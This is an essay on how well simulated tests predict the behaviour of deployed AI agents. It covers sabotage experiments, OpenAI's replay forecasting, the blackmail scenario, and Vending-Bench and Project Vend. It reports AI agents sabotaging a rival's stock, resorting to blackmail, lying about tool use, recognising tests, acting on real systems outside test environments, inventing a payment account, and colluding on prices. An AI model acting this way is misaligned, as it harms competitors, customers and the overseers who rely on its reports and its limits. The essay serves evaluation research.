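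Suppose an agent competes with another for customers and can destroy its rival's stock. In half the runs, the setting is a game-like town, and the description of the tool for destroying stock mentions vengeance. In the other half, the setting is ordinary warehouse software, where a plainly named command writes off stock and the agent happens to have access to the rival's account. The rules and consequences are the same in both settings. Within each setting, the agent gains customers in half the runs if the rival has nothing to sell, and gains nothing in the other half.

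| Version | If the model continues a story | If the model pursues its goal by harmful means |
|---|---|---|
| Town, something to gain | Often destroys the stock | Often destroys the stock |
| Town, nothing to gain | Often destroys the stock | Rarely destroys it |
| Warehouse, something to gain | Rarely destroys it | Often destroys the stock |
| Warehouse, nothing to gain | Rarely destroys it | Rarely destroys it |

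The second and third versions distinguish between the explanations. The researchers should also bury the opportunity among hundreds of dull records, so that it doesn't stand out as the point of the plot, and repeat the experiment with several stories. Both the story and the incentive may raise the rate.

Nobody seems to have run this exact experiment, but some evidence comes close. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a study by Lindner and colleagues that examined simulated audits of Gemini agents. Measured sabotage fell to almost nothing when the environments were more realistic and the agents received fewer nudges to misbehave. This supports the sceptic's view in those scenarios. But a nudge can give an agent a motive as well as a storyline to follow, so the result doesn't show that sabotage would be rare in a realistic setting where the agent had something to gain.

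### Forecasts checked against real use

The most direct way to find out whether a test predicts deployed behaviour is to publish a forecast before release and compare it with what happens afterwards. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes such a check. OpenAI took recent ChatGPT conversations and replaced the old model's last reply with one from the model it planned to release. It then counted how often various kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about tool use, appeared in the new replies. The study covered about 1.3 million de-identified conversations with several GPT-5 models.

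OpenAI registered its forecasts for 20 kinds of behaviour in GPT-5.4 Thinking before the model's release, but made its forecasts for the other models after the fact. The median error across all the models was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate of a behaviour is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 7. OpenAI says the worst errors could be roughly ten times as large. For behaviours whose rate changed substantially after release, the forecasts were much more accurate than those based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts or on the assumption that nothing would change.

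Replaying real conversations also solves much of the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly 100% of standard benchmark tasks. Replayed conversations are real up to the last message, so they contain little that suggests a test.

The method is harder to apply to agents, because a single session can involve hundreds of tool calls to files and websites that have since changed. Repeating those calls on live systems could also do damage, and in 2026 agents under test acted on real systems outside their test environments. OpenAI therefore had a second language model simulate the tools. At first, a program that compared simulated sessions with real ones mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected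 by chance, when the simulator had access to the original session, the code the agent had worked on and a database of earlier tool responses. Good information about the environment also made a large difference for Trace2Env, the simulator built from recordings of real games.

OpenAI ran the whole study on its own models and data, and outsiders cannot repeat it because the conversations are private. When OpenAI used a public collection of chats instead, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the estimates would still be useful to an outside auditor. The method generates only one reply per conversation, so it cannot reproduce a feud or a slow change in an agent over weeks. Users may also behave differently with a new model, and old conversations cannot contain requests that people have not yet thought of.

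Rare events are a further limit. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The overall risk of a harmful act is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{situation}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{situation}).$$

The blackmail scenario estimates only the second factor, for a situation that Anthropic made as tempting as it could. A replay estimates the product of the two factors but not each one separately. Suppose one conversation in ten million gave an agent both a motive for blackmail and a secret to exploit, and the agent resorted to blackmail half the time. A replay of a million conversations would have only about a 5% chance of containing a case, but a billion real conversations would contain about 50. To forecast those 50 cases, a company would need to estimate how often such situations arise, and use the simulated scenario to estimate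 how often the agent resorts to blackmail in them.

### A simulated shop and a real one

In Vending-Bench, a test closely related to the simulated shop assistant, a language model runs a simulated vending machine. Petersson (2026), a co-founder of the evaluation company Andon Labs, explains in his talk *Vending-Bench* that he and his co-founder wanted to test whether an agent could keep making coherent decisions over a long time. They published the first version in early 2025. A few weeks later, Andon Labs and Anthropic opened a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the name Claudius. The experiment, called Project Vend, allows a rare comparison between a simulated job and a real one.

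| Trial | Shop | Duration | Money | Reported problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench, first version | Simulated | Simulated months, many runs | The best models usually made a profit | Forgotten orders, misread deliveries, long digressions |
| Project Vend, phase one | Real, one office | One month | Loss | Sales below cost, an invented payment account, an identity crisis |
| Project Vend, phase two | Real, three cities | No clean break from phase one | Loss-making weeks became rare | Manipulation by people, legal trouble |
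| Vending-Bench competition, August 2026 | Simulated, three rival machines | One simulated year | Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 | Price deals made and broken |

One kind of failure appeared in simulation before it appeared in deployment. In the first version of Vending-Bench, every model had some runs that went off course, and some agents drifted into long digressions from which they rarely recovered. Claudius's belief that it could turn up in a blazer was the same general kind of failure, although that specific belief could not have been predicted. Newer models still had this problem. The title of The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* refers to a similar digression in the second phase.

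The expensive failures in the first phase were different. Employees persuaded Claudius to sell them tungsten cubes for far less than it had paid. Vending-Bench was unlikely to reveal this weakness because its customers do not bargain. Even in the second version, sales depend on the price, day, season and weather, according to the summary *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. An agent could run such a machine perfectly and still give away its stock to a customer who asked for it. Claudius also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, a mistake that matters only when customers need payment instructions.

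Someone who had seen only the simulation would therefore have correctly expected erratic behaviour but misjudged where most of the trouble would come from. The simulation lacked customers who could talk. Simulated customers could fill this gap, but those in the customer service studies were mostly too polite to have exposed the weakness.

Vending-Bench 2 is a harder test. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day for its machine and goes bankrupt if it misses ten payments. Suppliers may try to cheat it, deliveries may arrive late or not at all, and customers may demand refunds. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* notes that this version builds on lessons from real deployments. This should make the test more realistic, but it can't count as an independent prediction of problems Andon Labs had already seen in real shops.

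In the second phase of Project Vend, the shop expanded to New York and London, and San Francisco got a second machine. Anthropic's figures show that weeks with a loss largely disappeared as the phase went on. At one point, according to the summary *Project Vend*, the business had reached $2,649 of its $15,000 target for a quarter. Claudius ran on newer models in this phase, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, but it also got better tools for tracking customers and stock, a second agent as its chief executive and a third that made merchandise. As IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out, these changes came together, so the results do not show which of them helped. A simulation could test each change separately.

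The real shop was also an unusual deployment. Its customers worked for an AI company and knew they were dealing with an AI system, so they had the skill and motive to test its limits. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines, all in the offices of companies in or close to the AI field. An agent running a vending machine in a railway station might meet fewer people who try to trick it and more who are in a hurry or want to steal. The real shop's first phase was also only a single one-month run.

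Simulations can also reveal problems that haven't had a chance to arise in a real shop. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines on the same simulated street and could email one another under pseudonyms. The models began to coordinate their prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. Price-fixing agreements between competitors are illegal in many countries, so a company would want to find this problem in a simulation first. The result doesn't show how often the same models would fix prices in a real market, where their instructions might mention the law and their owners might read the emails.

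Andon Labs has since moved on to real cafés, stores and radio stations run by AI agents, and Petersson describes turning their operating histories into tests that other models can repeat. An evaluator could, for example, restore the records of Claudius's shop to the moment before an employee first asked for cheap tungsten, and run a new model from that point a hundred times. The employee's actual messages would be usable only until the new model answered differently from Claudius. After that, a simulated employee would have to continue the haggling, and the result would depend heavily on how soon that employee gave up.
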